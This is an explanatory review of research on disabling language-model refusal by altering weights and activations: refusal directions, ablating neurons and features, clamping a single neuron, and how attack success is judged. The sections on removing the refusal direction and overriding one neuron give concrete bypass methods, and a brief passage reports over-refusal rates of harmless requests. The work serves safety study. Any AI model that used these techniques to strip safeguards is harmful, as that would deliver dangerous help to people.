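# Robustness of AI safety behaviors to targeted changes in weights and activations

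## Refusal, weights and activations: what can be changed and how failure is measured

Refusal is the behavior in which a language model declines a request that its developer regards as harmful, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. It is the most studied *safeguard*, a term for any trained behavior or outside filter that stops a model from giving harmful help. A trained refusal arises from the same billions of stored numbers that let the model write letters and solve equations, rather than from a separate rule or line of code. Anyone who can alter those numbers, or the signals they produce while the model runs, may be able to weaken it. Interpretability research, the study of how models compute their outputs, has mapped the places inside a model that matter most for refusal. Whether refusal is also easiest to disable in those places depends largely on how "matter" is defined.

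### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Then a feed-forward network, made up of thousands of neurons, works on each position separately: every neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing $h$ for the stream as it enters a layer:

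$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h)$, and then $h'' = h' + \text{FeedForward}(h')$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and starts again.

*Weights* are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Llama-3.1-8B, which is often used in this research, has about eight billion. *Activations* are the temporary numbers the model computes for a particular text, including the residual stream, the outputs of the heads and the values of the neurons. Since each part of a layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can remove one part's contribution and see how the model behaves without it. Much of the evidence about where refusal is located in a model comes from this method, called *ablation*.

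Many of the largest models have a further complication. In a mixture-of-experts model, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) sets out, several parallel networks called experts replace the single feed-forward network in a layer. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores, so that the layer's output is

$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$

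where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ the weight that the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses eight of them per token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights are active at a time. All of them still have to sit in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out, and the pools are growing: DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and Kimi-K2 has 384. A damaged expert does nothing to a token that the router sends elsewhere. A damaged router, on the other hand, can change which experts run at all.

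### How training produces refusal

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and a model with no other training rarely refuses requests. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests paired with the replies they want, adjusting the weights to make those replies more probable. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

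The public training data for the model Olmo 3 fit that figure. The tables in *Olmo 3* (2025) list 110,295 safety prompts among the 2,152,112 used for fine-tuning (5.1%), and 26,671 among the 259,922 used for preference training (10.3%), in which the model learns to favor the better of two replies. Not all of these teach refusal. Some are harmless requests that look dangerous, included to keep the model from refusing too much. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also found examples in Olmo's data that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests.

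The method of training matters as well as the data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same base models to refuse in three ways. On one set of harmful requests, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning brought this down to 34.3%, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning about safety to 6.7%, and a form of preference training to 1.2%. All three had a price. Of 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, the base model turned away 6.0%, and the trained versions turned away 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% respectively. (The preference-trained models learned from a different and smaller set of prompts, so some of their lead may come from the data.)

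Refusals also tend to have a standard shape. In a sample of 256 examples from one widely used safety dataset, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. The first word from a model trained on such text therefore largely determines whether it refuses. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, compared the average logit of words that typically open a refusal ("Sorry") with the average logit of words that open a compliant answer ("Sure"). Whichever average was higher correctly predicted the model's behavior for 94–100% of harmful prompts across three model families. Researchers can therefore read a model's decision from one position in the text. This also suggests why refusal might be easy to disrupt, since a modest shift in a few logits at that position can change the whole answer.

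Some newer models refuse less bluntly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company trains and evaluates its models against a written description of intended behavior. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. A model trained this way may answer a dangerous request with general, harmless information without saying "I can't". Most of the work on weights and activations concerns open models that refuse explicitly, with phrases like this.

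### Three kinds of change

Most attempts to get round refusal are jailbreaks, which change the request but not the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from tampering, which alters the model's weights or activations. Weights and activations can also be changed through the hardware that holds them. A *perturbation* is any of these changes to weights or activations, whether deliberate or accidental.

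A change to the weights affects every request until someone restores the original weights. It can be as broad as fine-tuning, which shifts millions or billions of weights slightly, or as narrow as an edit to one number. A change to activations lasts only as long as the software running the model keeps applying it. The software might add a fixed vector to the residual stream at every step (a steering vector) or set the output of a head to zero. Hardware faults can also alter weights or activations. A disturbance in a memory chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1 (a bit flip) without any program writing the change. The model's file on disk remains correct while the copy in memory is wrong, so checking the file would not reveal the fault.

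These kinds of change can overlap. Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every run, and ablation studies use both. In practice, the kinds of change differ in the access they need and how long their effects last.

### Sensitive sites and fragile sites

Interpretability methods typically rank parts of a model, such as neurons, heads or directions in the residual stream, by how much they matter for refusal. A refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. A *sensitive site* is any weight, neuron, head, expert or direction that ranks high. A site can rank high for at least three reasons.

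Liu and colleagues found about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total in the model they studied, that govern the wording of refusals. When they ablated these neurons and ran the model on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful prompts, the form of the response changed in 80% of cases. Only three answers were harmful, and all three carried disclaimers. So the neurons affected how the model refused but had little effect on whether it did. Someone who looked only at the neuron ranking, or only at the change in wording, would probably have concluded that the neurons controlled whether the model refused.

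A site might also rank high because the whole model depends on it. Some weights in the early layers appear to serve every task, and damaging them ruins refusal along with grammar and arithmetic. Liu and colleagues argue that common ranking methods based on gradients (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each component) pick up generally important neurons like these. Their own method, which is meant to find neurons specific to one behavior, did better than the gradient methods on a Qwen model but worse on Llama.

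Finally, changing the site might make the model give harmful help instead of refusing, while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Only this outcome makes it a *fragile site*, a place where a small change is enough to disable a safeguard while the model stays useful. The central question is whether the sites that interpretability methods rank as most important for refusal are also fragile sites.

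Each part of that definition needs its own measurement, and "small" is the least settled. A change can be measured by the number of weights or bits altered or by the length of an added vector, and one that is small by one measure may be large by another. Usefulness at least has a working convention. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Under that limit, it tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, and at least one attack on every model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that refusal in such models does not withstand tampering in general, but not where refusal is fragile, because eight of the nine attacks were fine-tuning, which spreads its changes over many weights. The ninth, which disturbs activations, had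 comparatively mild effects on models of seven to eight billion weights.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of lost refusal is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered. For $n$ requests,

$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\text{answer}_i)$

where the judge $J$ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge is sometimes a person but mostly a program, and a great deal hangs on which program.

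Judges that look for refusal phrases need the least computation. A typical one, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), records a success if the answer has at least ten characters, is not an error message or a block by the provider, and contains none of 30 set phrases. A content judge, usually another language model, assesses whether the answer helps. The best-known scoring rules, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024), give a refusal zero and any other answer a score between 0 and 1 according to how specific and convincing it is.

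Suppose that someone perturbs a model and then sends it 100 harmful requests, with these (invented) results:

| What the answer does | Answers | Phrase judge | Content judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines with a stock phrase | 30 | failure | failure |
| Declines in other words | 8 | success | failure |
| Only repeats or translates the request | 7 | success | failure |
| Breaks down into incoherent text | 25 | success | failure |
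| Gives specific help | 20 | success | success |
| Opens with a stock phrase, then gives specific help | 10 | failure | success |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **60%** | **30%** |

The phrase judge gives a rate twice as high as the other judge's. The judges disagree on 50 of the 100 answers, but their rates differ by only 30 points because some of the errors cancel out. With slightly different numbers, the rates could have been identical even though the judges disagreed on dozens of answers.

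In real tests, the gap between the two measures can be wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and tested three small open models. The attack success rate was 96.0% when judged by refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by content. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% figure is uncertain because they had not checked their content judge against human labels, but those 31 answers show that the 96.0% figure was less accurate.

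Incoherent text deserves particular suspicion here, because damage to a model's weights or activations is a good way of producing it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If a fraction $\alpha$ of answers is truly harmful, the expected rate is

$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly counts. A model broken so badly that it can't produce a harmful answer has $\alpha = 0$, and its reported success rate is then simply the judge's rate of false alarms. One published judge had counted answers made up of nothing but placeholder or end-of-text markers as harmful, until its makers filtered them out.

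The measured failure rate also depends on the number of tries. A model that answers a given request one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of answering it at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of one method's best-of-392 rate (89%) with another's single-try rate (31%). A study of perturbed weights needs a baseline from the unperturbed model with the same number of tries.

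Even a careful content judge can miss lost ability, since a specific and convincing answer may be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on ability loss and searched for the most harmful-looking result, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Judged on refusal alone, the attack would have looked highly successful. In the invented example, the 30% would suggest a fragile site if the model's exam score had barely changed, but mostly general damage to the model if the score had dropped by two thirds.

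How much ability a model keeps after an attack is hard to predict. Because dangerous answers are hard to grade, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the right answer is known. Accuracy after a successful jailbreak fell by as much as 92%. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% in a small Claude model and 7.7% in the strongest one they tested. These figures come from attacks that changed only the prompt, so they don't carry over to changes to the model itself, where researchers have to measure ability again each time.

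### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards don't depend on the main model's weights. AI companies also run separate classifiers that block harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes tests of one such classifier. Because these classifiers have their own weights, they still work after a perturbation removes refusal from the main model, and they may well block the answers it no longer withholds. A detector that reads the main model's activations is less independent, because the same perturbation could alter the signals it relies on.

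A filter protects only when someone runs it. A person who downloads an open model can run it without a filter, leaving only the safeguards that training built into the weights. Besides refusal, these can include a lack of dangerous knowledge, if the developer kept it out of the model or tried to remove it. A filter is also normally a neural network, so faults in memory can affect it too.

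## Where refusal appears in a model's activations

### One direction

Research on where refusal sits in the residual stream took its present form when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced it to one direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest of which had 72 billion weights. They ran harmful and harmless requests through each model and recorded the residual stream $h$ for each one. Written out, the refusal direction is

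$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(\text{harmless}_j)$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream had only three entries and averaged (4, 2, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 2, 5) on harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 0, −4), or $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0, −0.8) when scaled to length 1. The product $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how strongly the direction is present in a particular activation. For $h$ = (5, 7, 0) it comes to 3. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it:

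$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r = (3.2,\ 7,\ 2.4)$

The result has no component along $r$, and the part at right angles to $r$, here the 7, is unchanged. Adding the direction means adding a multiple of $r$.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction throughout a model, it answered harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, that it would otherwise have refused. When they added the direction, the model refused harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on most ability tests, but it did affect TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In a later replication on seven models, TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 points.

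This looks like a fragile site in the sense defined earlier, because changing one dimension out of thousands disables refusal while the model stays useful. The effect isn't always complete, though. In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, which leaves a fair amount of refusal unexplained.

Arditi and colleagues also cautioned that the meaning of the direction was unclear. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, in how dangerous they are and in how the model replies, and the difference between their average activations mixes all three.

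### Several directions

Averaging produces only one direction for each place where researchers record the stream, so it couldn't have shown whether there were others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for them. Adding more of a vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They worked with models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and scored answers to JailbreakBench with a StrongREJECT content judge.

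In all of these families, they found groups of up to five mutually perpendicular vectors in which any combination with non-negative coefficients also controlled refusal. They called such a group a cone and tested each one with 256 random combinations. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the combinations worked badly, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones.

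Five perpendicular vectors needn't mean five mechanisms. Removing one of two perpendicular vectors leaves the other untouched at that point in the network, but later layers are non-linear and can mix them again. That is what happened: when Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, the other became weaker in later layers, and the same held in reverse. They therefore proposed a stricter test, based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are *representationally independent* if, at every layer examined,

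$\cos(h, \lambda) = \cos(h_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda)$ and $\cos(h, \mu) = \cos(h_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu)$

Several directions came close enough to this standard to count. Each new direction affected refusal less than the earlier ones, but still clearly more than a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and removing four raised it more than removing the averaged direction alone. Removing several averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that they were versions of the same direction.

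A search through thousands of dimensions might turn up vectors that break refusal but play no part in the model's normal working. The researchers partly addressed this concern by optimizing text to suppress the first independent direction. The text got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did, so text input alone can affect it. A harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that every search aimed at the same target answers, which the model had produced with its averaged direction removed or added. The directions may therefore be less distinct than they appear in the independence test.

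### Judging harm and declining to help

This leaves open what a refusal direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this question by studying the harmful requests that a model mistakenly accepts and the harmless ones that it mistakenly refuses. The activations for an accepted harmful request should resemble those for other harmful requests if they reflect harmfulness, or those for other accepted requests if they reflect the model's decision to accept or refuse.

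In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that chat software adds after the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. These groupings give separate directions for harm and refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

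Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a request about baking a cake, a model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the unaltered model correctly answered "Certainly". In their example, adding the refusal direction changed this answer to "No", so the direction favored a refusing word even where that word meant the request was safe.

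A reader commenting on a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question and that a true refusal would decline to answer it. The researchers accepted much of this, replying that "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the direction may mostly produce words of refusal. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the neurons described earlier control the wording of refusals far more than whether the model refuses.

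The harm signal seems to be the sturdier of the two. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the signal barely changed. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for it in 12 models, most of them very small. Some had never had chat training, and others were "abliterated", meaning that someone had edited refusal out of them. A single direction fitted on 100 examples of each kind separated harmful from harmless requests with a mean AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

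Researchers can sometimes detect a signal in a model's activations that the model does not act on. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an extreme case in Codestral-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer programming model. Researchers could detect harm from its activations with an AUROC of 1.00, yet the model rarely refused anything, and amplifying its refusal direction produced garbled text before it produced a refusal. The developer had given the model little safety training, so it had hardly any refusal behavior to amplify.

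Models with safety training can show the same gap between the harm signal and refusal when requests aren't in English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B on 385 harmful requests, each in English and 17 other languages. Llama's attack success rate rose from about 8% in languages with plentiful training data to over 70% in those with little. Simple classifiers could still identify the harmful requests from the activations in all but the least-resourced languages, but those activations often didn't extend far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the harm signal also faded to near chance in the later layers. The judge counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so the success rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. This doesn't affect the evidence for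 the gap, which requires only that the model fail to refuse.

It is less certain how far the two-signal account holds across model families, and findings about refusal in one family are a poor guide to another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the account to GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the cosine between the harm and refusal signals was 0.16. But of the four models compared in the paper, only OLMo and GPT-OSS appeared to base refusal on harm specifically, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is a correlation. A third model responded to moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were unclear. The models also differed in how early refusal was determined.

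If a model's activations still represent harm when the model no longer refuses, the weak point is probably the connection between the harm and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) starts from that diagnosis and fine-tunes models to link the two directions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides danger. They may lack information or an ability (like looking at a picture), or be asked about a human life they don't have. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for missing information or abilities.

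Adding these different directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. The researchers chose 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones so that the unaltered model refused exactly half of each type. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% for requests the model should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% for harmless ones. The style of refusal varied by direction. One direction produced remarks about being an AI, another brief statements of confusion, and others warnings about the law or about harm.

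Some of this agreement comes from the strength of the push, because once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions are no longer visible. The broad pattern held in all three models, but the direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception in Qwen, where it left refusal at 50% and 47%, about where it had started.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety topics collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues then pooled refused requests and counted how many each removal turned into answers. In Gemma, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal turned at most 14.1% into answers. The highest figure in Llama was 39.1%, and the figures in Qwen ranged from 0.9% to 73.5%. Removing a direction averaged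 over requests of all 11 kinds turned 81.1% into answers in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Removing the safety direction had little effect in this pooled test (1.8% in Gemma), which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the earlier test. The figures for single directions should therefore be read with some caution.

The mixed direction is still a single direction, but the experiment undermines the idea that any narrow sample of refusals will reveal it. To see what the 11 directions had in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, drawn from a list of many thousands. Because only a few features are active for any given text, they are easier to interpret. The researchers found a small core of features shared across the different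 kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one style or subject. Vectors rebuilt from the leading features of the 11 directions had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

### Features that take over

Despite the shared core, removing selected features ended refusal for only some harmful requests. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 861 such requests. For each request, they searched for a set of features whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer, as judged by a content classifier. Before any removal, Gemma answered 4 of the requests and Llama answered 71. Afterwards, Gemma answered 33% and Llama 70%. Removing the same number of active features at random produced five harmful answers in Gemma and none in Llama, so the choice of features mattered.

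Most of the features in these sets were inactive on the requests in question (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama), but removing them still mattered. When the researchers removed only the active features, successes fell from about 600 requests to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Removing a feature whose value stays at zero changes nothing, so the inactive features must have become active once the others were removed. Researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

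The evidence that the dormant features are a real backup for refusal is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. In Llama, 74% of them activated at formatting tokens, nearly always at the marker that opens every text. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so that first position can't contain anything about the request. Features that activate there can't be a second detector of harm. They are more likely a disturbance caused by the removal, though later positions may pick it up. In Gemma, the activity was spread over more positions. When the researchers forced the dormant features on during harmless requests, Gemma called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it, whereas Llama produced broken sentences containing "no". But the evidence rests on one set of autoencoders per model, and Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained from different random starts share only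 about 30% of their features.

This kind of redundancy complicates any ranking of sensitive sites. For example, a model might refuse whenever its parts together contribute at least 2 units toward refusal. Part A normally contributes 3 units, and part B contributes 3 only when A is missing.

| Removed | A contributes | B contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | refuses |
| A | 0 | 3 | refuses |
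| B | 3 | 0 | refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | answers |

If refusal needs at least one of two parts, A and B, a study that removed one part at a time would score both as unimportant. A method that measured activity would rank A high, even though A isn't a fragile site, since losing it alone changes nothing. Redundancy therefore protects against small local damage, but not against a change to something the parts share. If A and B both act by pushing the residual stream along the refusal direction, removing that direction cancels the effect of both. This would explain how refusal can survive the loss of many individual features but still fail after the change that Arditi and colleagues made.

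### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models have a further kind of redundancy because the chain of thought they write before answering goes back into the model as input. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this text from that of the activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that the model always refused, and steered it away from refusal with a direction computed from averages.

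| Steering during the answer | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten earlier under steering | 48% |

Reasoning that the model wrote before steering, which often gave ethical grounds for refusing, limited the rate to 39%. This protection disappeared when the model could write new reasoning during steering, and the new text preserved about half of the effect after the steering stopped. Longer reasoning therefore helps only against a change that arrives after the reasoning is finished, because a change present from the start affects the reasoning too.

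These results cover a single model and measure whether it complied, but not how useful its answers were. Yang and colleagues did check their methods of judging compliance against 50 hand-labeled answers. A list of refusal phrases caught only 36% of this model's refusals, so they used a safety classifier that agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

### What a direction is

A refusal direction is a pattern across the full width of a model's residual stream rather than a single spot inside the model. In Qwen 2.5, that width is 1,536 numbers in the version with 1.5 billion weights and 5,120 in the version with 14 billion. Many different weights help to produce the pattern.

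The arithmetic shows how thinly the pattern can be spread. The squares of the entries of $\hat r$ add up to 1, so in a stream of width $d$ a typical entry has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.014 when $d$ is 5,120. If one number in the stream changes by an amount $\delta$, the stream moves along the refusal direction by

$\hat r_j\,\delta \approx 0.014\,\delta$

An error in a single activation should therefore have little effect on refusal, unless the error is enormous (a single flipped bit can cause such an error) or falls on an unusually large entry. But a vector added across the whole width can weaken refusal if it overlaps with the refusal direction, even if the vector was meant for another purpose.

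Permanently removing the refusal direction takes away only one of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions, but it requires changing billions of weights, across every part of the model that writes to that stream. The direction is therefore an easy target for someone who controls the software that runs the model or can rewrite its file. Someone who can change only a few stored bits can't tell from the direction which ones would matter.

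## Removing neurons, attention heads and experts

Ablation can show which of a model's components refusal depends on. If it depends on a handful of neurons, attention heads or experts, removing them should stop the model from refusing. Experiments testing this have produced conflicting results, most sharply in two neuron studies from April and May 2026.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

In the April study, Liu and colleagues found that 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B affected the wording of refusals far more than whether the model refused. Removing the 50 shrank the gap between the logits of refusing and complying words by 64% on the 16 requests that the researchers had used to find the neurons, and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%, so by this measure the 50 neurons are clearly sensitive sites.

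The full answers changed much less than the logits. For 296 of the 520 AdvBench requests, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that called the act illegal and described the legal consequences but gave no help. Another 96 answers became unclear, and some of these opened like a short story or a magazine article on the harmful subject before changing course. The three harmful answers all concerned computer security. On 7 of 17 requests about suicide, the removal turned an unclear answer into a plain refusal. The warnings persisted when the researchers removed 500 neurons, which led them to describe the trained refusal as a thin layer of phrasing over a more robust tendency from pretraining.

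Another test in the same paper had less reassuring results. The intact model refused 14 of the 16 original requests. Judging by the first 60 tokens of each answer, it complied with 12 of those 14 after the 50 neurons were removed, and with all 14 after 1,000 were removed. This is hard to reconcile with the 3 harmful answers in 520. The researchers may have counted a warning without a stock refusal as compliance, in which case the 12 answers again show a loss of stock phrasing. Or these requests, which were used to select the neurons, may have been easier than most to turn from refusal to compliance.

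### One neuron, held at a fixed value

In May, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*. They studied five Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-4B, and two Llama-3.1 models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights. They held a single neuron's activation at a chosen value, whatever the text, instead of removing neurons. They compared this with removing the refusal direction throughout the network, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The figures are averages over the seven models.

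| Change | Coherent answers without refusal | Answers flagged as unsafe | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron held at a fixed value | 91.7% | 91.9% | −8.8 points |
| A gentler version of the override | 90.4% | 90.1% | −0.6 points |
| Refusal direction removed | 93.1% | 91.6% | −0.3 points |

The first column gives scores from a language model acting as judge, and the second gives scores from Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text. Both used the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, and neither checked whether the harmful help was correct. The exam is MMLU, which is easier than the related MMLU-Pro. Results varied widely around the averages. With the fixed value, the largest Llama model lost 18.2 points, well beyond a 10% limit on lost ability. The smallest Qwen model lost only 0.6 points, but its refusal also failed less often (77%).

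With the gentler version, the neuron comes close to being a clear example of a fragile site. The intervention changes only one of hundreds of thousands of activations, but Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed value can push the neuron far outside its normal range. When they tried the five highest-ranked neurons in each model, the first was not always the best one to override.

Overriding a single entry of the residual stream had a weaker effect. Overriding the most effective entry found ended refusal for 45% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 39% in Qwen3-8B. A neuron has more influence because its vector affects every entry of the stream at once. In two of the seven models, the chosen neuron's vector was closer to the refusal direction than any other neuron's in its layer, but the cosine similarities were still below 0.2.

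These neurons also respond to harmful requests without any intervention. XSTest contains 200 harmful requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.975 for Llama Guard, a separate model with eight billion weights. The neurons in the other six models scored between 0.85 and 0.91. The Llama-3.1-8B neuron caught more of the harmful requests than Llama Guard (95% against 83%), but it also raised more false alarms, and the researchers had chosen the threshold that worked best on this test. Overriding a neuron replaces the value that a detector based on it would read, so an override could disable the detector along with refusal.

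### Why the two results differ

Much of the conflict probably arises because removing a neuron's contribution is different from forcing the neuron to an abnormal value. This is an inference from the two sets of results, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Suppose that ten neurons each add 1 unit toward refusal and that the model refuses when the total is at least 2. Removing one neuron leaves 9 units, so the model still refuses. Forcing that neuron to contribute −12 brings the total to −3, so the model answers, even though the other nine neurons are working normally. Researchers could therefore correctly conclude both that the neuron is unimportant when removed and that overriding it is enough to end refusal.

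Some of Kazemi and colleagues' other findings fit this account. Qwen3-14B had three neurons that each ended refusal when overridden alone. If the three are redundant, removing one should change little, so the override must be adding a push in the opposite direction. If refusal instead needs all three, removing one would be enough to end it, and the account fails for that model. Kazemi and colleagues also found that amplifying single neurons that respond to mentions of suicide made three Qwen3 models bring suicide into harmless stories and poems, which is hard to explain as the effect of removing a neuron.

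The studies also chose neurons from different parts of the network. In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues' 50 neurons are all in roughly the last fifth of the network. Kazemi and colleagues searched only the first two thirds of each model's layers, so they could not have picked any of the same neurons. A neuron near the end can do little except alter the words the model is about to produce, while an earlier neuron's output passes through many more layers and can change what they compute. This would explain why Liu and colleagues' neurons seem to affect mainly phrasing, though this is again an inference.

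Which neurons are identified as "safety neurons" depends partly on how researchers score them, as Liu and colleagues' own checks show. When they split their requests at random and ranked the neurons on each half, 47 of the top 50 were the same. When they defined refusal by a different opening word, only about 30% were the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected a separate set of neurons for each of four successive words of a refusal. Removing one of these sets made the model comply with 14 of 16 requests, but removing any of the others made it comply with none, and removing all four together made it comply with only one.

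Different judging doesn't explain much of the conflict, since both studies looked at the content of answers as well as their opening words.

A third study complicates the contrast between removal and override. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) removed the 0.1% of neurons that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in eight Llama and Qwen models, by setting them to zero. This was about seven times the share in Liu and colleagues' study. Refusals, counted by keywords, fell by more than half in six of the eight models (from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B), while MMLU scores changed by at most a point.

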